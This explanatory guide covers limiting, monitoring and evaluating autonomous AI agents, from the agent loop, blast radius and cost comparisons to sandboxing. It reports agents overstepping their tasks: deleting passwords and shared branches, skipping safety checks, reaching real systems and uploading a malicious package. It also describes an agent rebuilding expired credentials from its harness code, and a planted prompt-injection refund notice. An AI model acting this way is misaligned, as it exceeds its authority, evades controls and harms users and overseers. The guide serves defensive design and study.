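# Bounding and monitoring the consequences of autonomous AI agents

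## How an agent's actions cause harm

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human approval of individual steps. While a person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, an agent edits files, sends emails or moves money itself, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, surveyed 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that software development accounted for 90% of downloads, but agents also handle accounts, payments and customer service. Bounding the consequences of an agent means limiting how much damage its actions can do, and monitoring it means watching it closely enough to step in.

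### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, but ordinary software can turn that text into actions by running the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command or edit a record. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the changes they make often matter more than the final message.

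An online shop might use a support agent that reads customer messages, edits orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The model outputs a request to look up the customer's orders, and the result shows one £40 kettle, delivered on Tuesday. The model then outputs a request to refund that order, the payment service pays the refund, and the confirmation goes into the prompt. The model writes the customer a polite reply. All of this happens, including the payment, before anyone at the shop has read any of it.

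Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components, and the shop has all four. The model picks the next step. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its loop, supplies its tools and enforces rules. The tools are the order look-up, the order editor, the refund function and the outgoing mail. The environment is what those tools act on, which here means the live order database, the shop's payment account and the customers' inboxes.

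Definitions of these components differ. Anthropic puts the model's instructions in the harness and the product it runs in under the environment, while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) counts the operational configuration as part of the harness too. These differences matter less than knowing which component contains a given rule. "No refunds above £50" can be a sentence in the instructions, a check in the harness, or a limit that the payment provider sets on the account. A model can fail to follow the instruction, but the provider's limit applies whatever the model does.

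### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager action helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. The refund agent pays back the customer with the cracked kettle, notices that eleven other people bought kettles from the same batch, and refunds them too. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Such actions are hard to catch because the reasoning behind them contains nothing hostile and looks like sensible problem-solving.

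In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily this happens. They count an action as overeager if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location listed as sensitive. Each of their 500 test scenarios sets a harmless task that an agent can finish without overstepping, and includes a temptation just outside the task's limits. In one, the agent has to tidy a folder that holds some junk and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the passwords.

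Over about 7,500 runs, three of the products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the product and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. *SNARE* (2026), a similar benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its harmless tasks. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to tempt an agent, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The difference between harnesses is more useful, because a developer who can't retrain the model can still choose the harness.

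Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement and changed nothing else. The shop could easily write down some limits, but users rarely list everything that is off-limits. Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent with a written list checks its actions against the text and stops working out the boundaries for itself.

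In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, the refund agent might issue a batch of practice refunds in the shop's live system, believing it is the test system. Microsoft reports a case involving its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down any virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent matched the situation to a remembered one in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. The agent was authorized to use that command, and no attacker was involved.

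Prompt injection requires an attacker, who plants instructions in content the agent reads to redirect it from its user's task. For example, a customer's complaint about a kettle might end with a paragraph that looks like a notice from head office, announcing a new policy of refunding every order in full to a particular card. The refund agent is badly exposed because its job is to read what strangers write. Stein points out that an injection can do harm only if the agent comes across the planted text and has a tool that can act on it.

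A customer who lies about a cracked kettle is committing ordinary fraud, not prompt injection, and a human clerk might fall for it too. The list of four does not include people who direct an agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats such misuse as a separate risk.

The fourth reason, a misaligned model, is the most contested. In the standard case, the model pursues a goal of its own. Suppose training gave the shop's model a strong preference for high satisfaction scores. It refunds anyone who threatens a bad review and enters "item damaged" on each of those orders so the shop won't notice. When Anthropic described its four reasons, it wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice.

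On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after adding a fourth incident and studying the first three in depth, it revised that view and identified two forms of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet, and recklessness. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

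Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. They pursued that task with too little regard for anyone their actions affected, which puts their behaviour somewhere between overeager and misaligned. They were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

A developer can often work out the cause later. Microsoft observes that a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same by the time they run. If an agent wrongly refunds £5,000, the shop loses that money whatever the cause, and a £50 limit on the payment account stops the refund in all four cases.

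### Likelihood and blast radius

That limit reduces the damage a failure can do, but not the chance of one. Anthropic similarly divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, however unlikely that is.

Better models mainly make harm less likely. The blast radius, or how much harm an agent could do, depends on which tools, accounts and permissions people give it, and they give it more as they come to trust the model. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have immediately rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That access is now routine there and makes its developers more productive.

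An agent can become more reliable while its maximum expected loss rises. Suppose the shop's first model goes wrong in 1 run in 100 and can refund at most £50 per run. The expected loss is then at most 50p per run. A better model goes wrong in 1 run in 1,000, so the owner trusts it with a bulk-refund tool that reaches £200,000 of past orders. The new model is ten times as reliable, but the maximum expected loss has risen from 50p to £200 per run. Although most errors would cost far less than the maximum, at 500 runs a day something goes wrong every two days on average, and any of those errors could involve the bulk tool.

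The likelihood of harm also does not fall steadily as models become more capable. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. When Anthropic recreated part of the summer's incidents as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. This is a real improvement, but the rate is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well the test predicts behaviour outside it.

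A failure rate also depends on how many chances an attacker gets. Anthropic reports that, on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The second figure is more relevant to a shop that accepts messages from anyone, because an attacker can keep trying.

### Limiting what an agent can do, and shaping what it tends to do

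Safeguards divide in roughly the same way. Training, instructions and classifiers influence what an agent tends to do, so they make a bad action less likely but still possible. Isolated environments, missing credentials and spending limits restrict what the agent can do, whichever of the four reasons applies. For example, keeping a password out of an agent's environment prevents the agent from leaking it.

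A restriction is only reliable if the agent can't access the code that enforces it. During an early test of Microsoft's agent, its temporary login for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of its harness, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials for reuse. The harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but the agent could read its files. Microsoft has since moved such controls outside the environment where the agent's code runs.

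Hard limits are blunt. A £50 cap allows a £40 refund whether or not the customer deserves it, and a cap low enough to prevent every wrongful refund would prevent the rightful ones too. Within the limits, the shop depends on the model's judgement and on whoever checks it. Developers also get limits wrong, so relying on them alone is risky. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before the July incidents it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that layer failed.

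The layers act at different moments. Prevention comes before the first prompt, when the shop's developer leaves out the bulk-refund tool and sets the cap. Approval comes after the model requests a refund and before the harness executes it. The decision is made by a person or by an action classifier, which is a separate model that allows or blocks proposed tool calls. Monitoring begins with the first tool call and continues after the run has ended. Recovery comes last, once somebody knows that a refund was wrong, but the developer has to prepare it in advance. For example, a clerk can cancel a refund in the morning if the payment service holds refunds overnight, but if the service pays at once, the shop can only ask the customer for the money back.

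*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, is an early statement of much of this scheme. It gives the example of a user who wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and whose assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer, the company that deployed the assistant, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this, so the white paper discusses which precautions to expect of each. It proposes seven practices: evaluating whether the agent suits the task, constraining its actions and requiring approval for some of them, setting cautious default behaviour, making its activity legible to the user, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping the ability to shut it down. It also recommends that actions people review only afterwards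 be easier to reverse than those they approve first.

Shavit and colleagues state that none of the seven covers attackers who hijack an agent, which is a large omission for the refund agent. Agents have also gained far more access since then. Stein estimates from download figures that tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase, and their blast radius is much harder to work out in advance than that of a refund button.

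## Checking whether a simpler system would do the job

A fixed workflow is a program whose steps a developer sets in advance, even if some of those steps call a language model. Its blast radius is easy to work out because it can only take the steps written into it. If the shop's workflow has no bulk-refund step, no customer message can trigger a bulk refund. An agent can handle requests that nobody planned for, but its blast radius is less certain and it usually costs more to run. So before restricting an agent, a developer should check that it beats a simpler system by enough to justify its running costs, supervision and mistakes.

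### Success, baselines and test tasks

The developer first writes down what counts as success. The right customer should have received the right amount for the right order, and nothing else should have changed. The test should check this in the order database and the payment account after the run, not in the reply to the customer.

Different kinds of failure need to be counted separately, because handing a request to a clerk takes a few minutes of the clerk's time, while refunding the wrong card loses money that the shop may never recover. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, point out that tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In the records of their own runs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card.

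Next come the baselines, the simpler systems against which the developer compares the agent. For the shop, they might run from simplest to most elaborate like this:

- A rule with no model in it. The customer ticks "arrived damaged" on a form, and the shop refunds any item under £50 that it delivered in the past 30 days.
- One model call. The model reads the message and returns an order number and a reason, and ordinary code does the rest.
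- Repeated calls. The program asks the model again if its answer fails a check, for example because the order number belongs to another customer.
- A fixed workflow. Code looks up the order, one model call classifies the complaint, another drafts the reply, and code passes anything unusual to a clerk.
- A single agent that chooses its own steps.
- Several agents, perhaps one that investigates and another that decides.

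Each system has to improve on the simpler one before it, because a team of agents that easily beats the rule might still do worse than a single agent.

A fair comparison also requires tuning the baselines as much as the agent. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, gave every system they compared the same maximum budget for automatic prompt tuning, because developers tend to spend more effort on complicated systems. On a set of programming problems, tuning raised the accuracy of one single-call prompt from 20% to 82%. A developer who had compared an agent with the untuned prompt would have credited the agent with a gain that tuning the prompt could produce.

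All the systems then run on the same held-out tasks, which nobody used to build or tune the systems. The shop could set aside last month's customer messages. Leaked questions or answers are easy to miss. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for a set of runs on TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, when they discovered that the agent supplied with the test had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt, so they excluded that agent from their analysis. In eight runs on a different benchmark, agents found the answers online.

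Running each task once is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same request. In *When Do Agents Help?*, Metzger (2026) ran the same 40 texts three times, using a single model call for each text. The output was correctly structured for 35 texts in the first run, all 40 in the second and 37 in the third. A developer who saw only the second run would have thought the formatting problem was solved.

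### Accuracy against cost

Spending more on a system can raise its accuracy even if its design doesn't improve. If a program can check whether an answer is right, it can keep calling the model until it gets a right one. Comparing systems on accuracy alone therefore favours whoever spends the most.

Cost-controlled comparison of agents goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared three agents that had leading scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with three simple baselines. The agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) run the model's code and, if it fails the example tests, debug it, explore alternatives or reflect on what went wrong. The "retry" baseline called the model up to five times, stopping when the code passed the tests. "Warming" did the same while gradually increasing the randomness of the model's output. "Escalation"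 started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with any of the three baselines on HumanEval, so researchers had been crediting planning and reflection with gains that repetition alone could produce. They say such techniques may still help on harder problems. Each problem also came with tests that expose a wrong answer, which helped the baselines. Many applications lack such tests. The shop has no comparable way to check whether a kettle really arrived cracked, so retrying would help it less.

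Kapoor and colleagues plotted each system's accuracy against its cost. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose the shop's workflow resolves 70% of requests at $0.02 each, a single agent resolves 85% at $0.30, and a pair of agents resolves 83% at $0.60. The pair is off the frontier because the single agent is cheaper and more accurate. The workflow and the single agent are both on it, since the workflow is cheaper but the single agent is more accurate.

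A fourth system resolves 75% at $0.20, and none of the other systems beats it on both measures alone. But the shop could beat it by sending a random half of its requests to the workflow and the rest to the single agent, which would resolve 77.5% at an average of $0.16. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier through the possible mixtures and count the fourth system as beaten. In the 2026 leaderboard they also start the frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a developer can always choose to deploy nothing.

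The cost on the plot should be the actual bill at current prices. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to what a provider charges for it, and prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, fell by 80% after its release. A developer should also separate the cost of setting up a system from the cost of each run. When Kapoor and colleagues tuned a question-answering system for cost as well as accuracy, they cut the cost of each run by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the tuning after 1,350 tasks, which the shop would reach in under three days at 500 requests a day.

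### Agents against simpler systems in 2026

Metzger's study is close to the shop's question because it compared three ways of using one model for the same job. The job was to match passages of classical texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan with their English translations. In the direct version, the model returned the whole answer in one call. In the agent version, it could write and run code, search the web and check the format of its answer with a script. In the audited version, a second model reviewed the agent's work and could ask for revisions.

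On 452 fairly short texts, the direct call recovered 93.4% of the pairings that human editors had made, and the agent and the audited agent each recovered 93.9%. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. For the whole set, the direct call cost $1.16, the agent $2.03 and the audited agent $6.02. Metzger paid the first amount and calculated the other two from token prices, because those runs were on a subscription. The agent's input was 36 times that of the direct call because the loop resends the growing prompt at every step, but it cost only about 1.8 times as much because the provider charges a lower rate for text it has recently processed.

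The agent still did better than the direct call in some respects. Its output was correctly structured for all 452 texts, against 437 for the direct call, and a panel of three other models found defects in 0.70% of its passages, against 1.44%. The run records show that much of the difference in structure arose because the direct call had to retype the English text and sometimes altered a quotation mark or dropped a phrase. In 445 of its 452 runs, the agent instead wrote code to cut the passages out of the original. A developer who notices this can build a fixed workflow in which the model returns only the positions of the passages and ordinary code copies them. Trying an agent can be worthwhile even if the developer never deploys it, because its runs may reveal steps that the workflow lacks.

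The agent's lead was larger on ten long texts given whole, with the translator's notes. The direct call recovered 71.5% of the pairings, the agent 84.3% and the audited agent 92.1%. When Metzger applied a simple fix, cutting the same texts into chunks of about 850 words, all three recovered between 93% and 94%. However, Metzger used the answer key to locate the chunks. A real workflow would have to locate them without it and might do so less accurately.

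Metzger's audited agent used extra model calls for checking. Leins and colleagues tested three other uses for them, all fixed workflows in which the sequence of calls is set in advance. In the first, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. In the second, it makes three attempts and picks one. In the third, two copies of the model each write an answer, revise it after reading the other's work, and leave the final answer to a judge. Leins and colleagues ran the workflows with five models on 200 problems each from programming, chess and mathematics. The largest average gain over a single tuned call was 4.6 percentage points, and the workflows used roughly two to four times as many tokens as a plain call.

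The extra calls did not help more on harder problems, which is evidence against reserving an elaborate system for difficult cases. The benefit depended far more on the model. On the programming problems, making three attempts and picking one raised GLM 4.7 Flash's score by 18 points but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4. A developer who changes the model therefore has to repeat the comparison.

All of these tests were natural-cost comparisons, in which each system used as many tokens as its design called for and the researchers then added up the cost. An equal-budget comparison gives every system the same allowance. Leins and colleagues cite one by Tran and Kiela (2026), in which a single agent matched or beat several kinds of multi-agent system when all had the same number of tokens for reasoning. This suggests that some of the advantage multi-agent systems show elsewhere comes from using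 more tokens. The shop needs a natural-cost comparison to choose a system, because that is the cost it will pay. An equal-budget test would help it understand the result. If the agent wins at $0.30 per request, the shop should find out how well the workflow could do with $0.30, which would pay for 15 attempts.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent designs, letting each use as many tokens as it normally would. Every system used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks. The single agent got 76.65% right. One design, EvoAgent, beat it in every run and averaged 79.70%, using 1.27 times as many tokens. About two thirds of that net gain came from one set of reasoning puzzles, so it may not carry over to other kinds of task. The other five designs scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points lower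 than the single agent.

ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored lower overall. It scored 44 points lower on competition mathematics but 22 points higher on following detailed instructions. Fu and colleagues found that, across 371 school mathematics problems from one run, the discussion changed 36 of the first agent's answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right.

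On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files, a team of agents called Jarvis solved 46.7%, against 37.6% for the single agent. Jarvis, which plans a task and hands the parts to separate workers, also used 28% fewer tokens. The difference was 15 tasks in one run, and the result reversed when Fu and colleagues switched to a different model. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a set-up that creates helper agents as needed. With GPT-4.1 as its model, it solved 66.7% and used about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent. It ran under conditions too different for a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough that a developer should try more than one harness before giving up on agents for a task.

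The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has more evidence on harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. They mostly compared agents with one another, so developers can't use the results to decide whether they need an agent at all, but the results do show how much money a bad choice of agent wastes. In one test of web browsing, two combinations of model and harness were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Letting a model reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Harnesses built for a particular job were usually more accurate than a general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 runs on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, though the general-purpose one was usually cheaper.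 The models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the rankings are of little use now.

### What a refund request costs

To choose between systems on the frontier, the shop has to put a price on each one's failed requests. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, argue that token counts capture only part of an agent's cost, which also includes delays, tool fees, human supervision and harm to the outside world. They record risk separately from running costs because an action that uses few tokens, such as deleting a record, can do a lot of damage.

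Suppose the shop's fixed workflow costs $0.02 per request and leaves 30% of requests to staff, at $5 each. The average cost per request is 0.02 + 0.30 × 5 = $1.52. The agent costs $0.30 to run, needs $0.05 of monitoring and leaves only 15% to staff, but in 0.2% of cases it makes an error that costs $200. Its average is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.002 × 200 = $1.50. The agent costs 15 times as much to run as the workflow, but its average cost is two cents lower because staff time makes up so much of the total.

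If the shop caps refunds so that an error costs at most $50, the agent's average cost per request falls to $1.20. The shop can also try the workflow first and call the capped agent only when the workflow fails. The agent then handles 30% of requests and solves half of them, so 15% of all requests still go to staff. The average cost per request is 0.02 + 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.002 × 50) + 0.15 × 5, or about $0.91.

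| System | Running and monitoring | Staff | Costly errors | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | $0.02 | $1.50 | none | $1.52 |
| Agent | $0.35 | $0.75 | $0.40 | $1.50 |
| Agent with errors capped at $50 | $0.35 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $1.20 |
| Workflow first, then the capped agent | $0.13 | $0.75 | $0.03 | $0.91 |

The uncapped agent's two-cent lead depends on an error rate that the shop can hardly measure. The lead disappears if the agent makes its $200 error in 0.21% of requests instead of 0.2%. A test of 500 requests would contain one such error on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none. With the cap in place, the error rate could rise to 0.84% before the workflow became cheaper. The cap saves 30 cents per request and also makes the decision much less sensitive to the error rate.

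The $0.91 figure generously assumes that the workflow makes no costly errors and detects all its own failures. If it instead misses a tenth of its failures, 3% of all customers get a wrong answer that nobody follows up. If each of those answers costs the shop $20 in complaints and lost business, the combined system costs about $1.42 per request, more than the capped agent alone. The requests the workflow can't handle are also likely to take the agent more steps than average, but this matters less, because doubling the agent's running cost on those requests would add only nine cents to the total.

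### Evidence from real use

Held-out tasks can't show how customers and staff will respond to a new system. The safest next step is a shadow run, in which the agent receives live messages but the harness only records the refunds and edits the agent requests. Clerks handle the customers as usual, and the shop compares the agent's decisions with theirs. This puts no customer at risk, but if the agent asks for a photograph of the crack, the question never reaches the customer and the run can't continue realistically. Some disagreements will also turn out to be the clerk's mistake.

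In a staged release, the agent handles a small share of real requests, and the share grows if the results are good. The shop should pick those requests at random, which makes the release a randomised trial. If clerks choose them, they may pass on the easy ones, and the agent will look better than it is. At 5% of 500 requests a day, the shop would learn within weeks roughly how many requests the agent resolves. An error that occurs in 0.2% of cases would turn up only about once every 20 days, so measuring its rate would take much longer.

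Most published trials of this kind concern programmers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a well-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them faster.

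That result is out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. A second trial, begun in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, because the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One of them avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

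In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it does not update the 2025 estimate, which compared working with AI to working without it.

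Asking people is easier but less reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reviews an earlier trial of coding assistants with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which productivity rose by 26% on average. Junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. This fits METR's first result and suggests that a company should run its trial on the people who will use the system.

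In a trial described in *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic randomly gave 400 researchers access to Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, though that may be too little time for papers to appear. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents, and they produced more research than non-adopters. At least part of that difference may arise because productive people take up new tools sooner.

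The same self-selection problem affects a figure that Anthropic uses to promote auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode users among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and merge. Anthropic does not explain whom it compared these users with, or whether they already shipped more before they switched. People who choose auto mode may well be those who already use the agent most. The figure also compares two ways of running the same agent, so it does not show whether an agent beats a simpler system.

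*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study at Microsoft, shows how to deal with at least some of this. The researchers studied engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged anyway. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, they found no significant effect, so the adopters' output had probably not already been growing faster than their colleagues'.

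Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared weeks when the same engineer used the tools more or less. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. This comparison rules out differences between people as the explanation, but an engineer may use the tools more in weeks when the work is easier.

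Their data also show self-selection. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests per week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. A simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute this existing difference to the tool, and Anthropic's 25% may include a similar difference. Anthropic could check this with its own data, because in August 2026 it made auto mode the default for Team customers but at first left Enterprise customers to opt in. Comparing how the number of pull requests changed in the two groups would remove much of the self-selection, though the groups may differ in other ways.

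Even a fair comparison of pull requests measures activity more than value. Ten small changes count for more than one large one, and each needs a reviewer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised the amount of coding work, but output rose by less, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews similar findings from the analytics company Faros AI, based on data from 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

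A closed ticket is the refund agent's equivalent of a pull request. An agent can close many tickets by refunding everyone or sending confident wrong answers, so the shop should count only the tickets that customers don't reopen, and weigh that count against the time clerks spend correcting the rest.

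## Isolating the agent from files, machines and networks

Once the shop has decided that an agent is worth using, the developer has to limit what it can reach. An agent whose only tools are an order look-up, an order editor and a refund button can't reach much else. But customers also send photographs and spreadsheets, and the shop might let the agent write and run short programs to read them. Those programs can open any file and contact any website that the account running them can. The agent's blast radius then includes everything that account can reach on the machine and over the network.

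The harness can check each command before running it, but it can't control what the command does next. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a command starts another program, the harness can no longer monitor what that program does. Attackers often use an approved tool to launch a forbidden one this way. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. The operating system or a separate machine enforces those limits, so they apply to every program the agent starts.

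### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the agent's code shares a kernel with the host, the machine it runs on. If it does, a flaw in that kernel could let the code take over the host.

A process sandbox runs a program directly on the host under a list of rules, and the kernel refuses any request that breaks them, such as writing outside a certain folder. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A container gives the program its own file system and its own list of running processes, but the host's kernel still handles its requests. gVisor, a container system from Google, adds a program that acts as the container's kernel and filters requests to the host's kernel.

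A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel must still break out of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual parts removed so that it starts quickly.

Prasakis (*SideKernel*, 2026) ranks containers below microVMs for security but finds process sandboxes harder to rank. Seatbelt, one such sandbox, shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a policy on everything the sandboxed program does, so the comparison depends on which attacks the developer expects.

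*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times for most of these sandboxes, and *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives one for full virtual machines.

| Type | Kernel | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's | 6 to 30 milliseconds |
| Container (Docker) | Host's | 300 milliseconds |
| Container with gVisor | Host's, behind a filter | 200 milliseconds |
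| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | 100 milliseconds |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | Often tens of seconds |

The microVM starts faster than either container, so stronger isolation is not always slower. Wang and Zheng built the 6-millisecond sandbox themselves, and all of these startup times depend on the machine. *Readie* (2026) points out that a sandbox must also load the software packages and data a program needs before the program can run, and these times don't include that wait.

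For most agents these delays are small compared with the time the model takes to respond. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Start-up time matters more if every command gets a new sandbox. If each sandbox took 300 milliseconds to start, 200 commands would add a minute to a task, while using one container for the whole task would add less than a second.

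NVIDIA warns that old sandboxes accumulate passwords, code and files from earlier jobs, all of which are useful to an attacker. It recommends destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule. The shop could start a new one for each conversation, so that a malicious message from one customer can't reach another customer's photographs.

Setting up a sandbox is often a bigger burden than the slowdown it causes. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the set-up effort as minimal for the process sandbox on a Mac, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine.

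### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products, because they run in different places and serve different users.

The chat product claude.ai runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another. This setup keeps the potential damage small, but Claude can't work directly on the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

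Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs the project's files and the developer's tools. At first it had no sandbox. Claude could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network, and within weeks users were paying less attention to permission requests. Anthropic then added a process sandbox. Commands inside it can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and have no network access by default. Commands that stayed within those limits no longer needed permission, and permission requests fell by 84%.

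This sandbox has large gaps unless the user configures it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude's file-editing and web tools run outside it, as do local tool servers, small programs that connect the agent to other software. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after a person or a classifier approves. An organisation can turn off both fallbacks.

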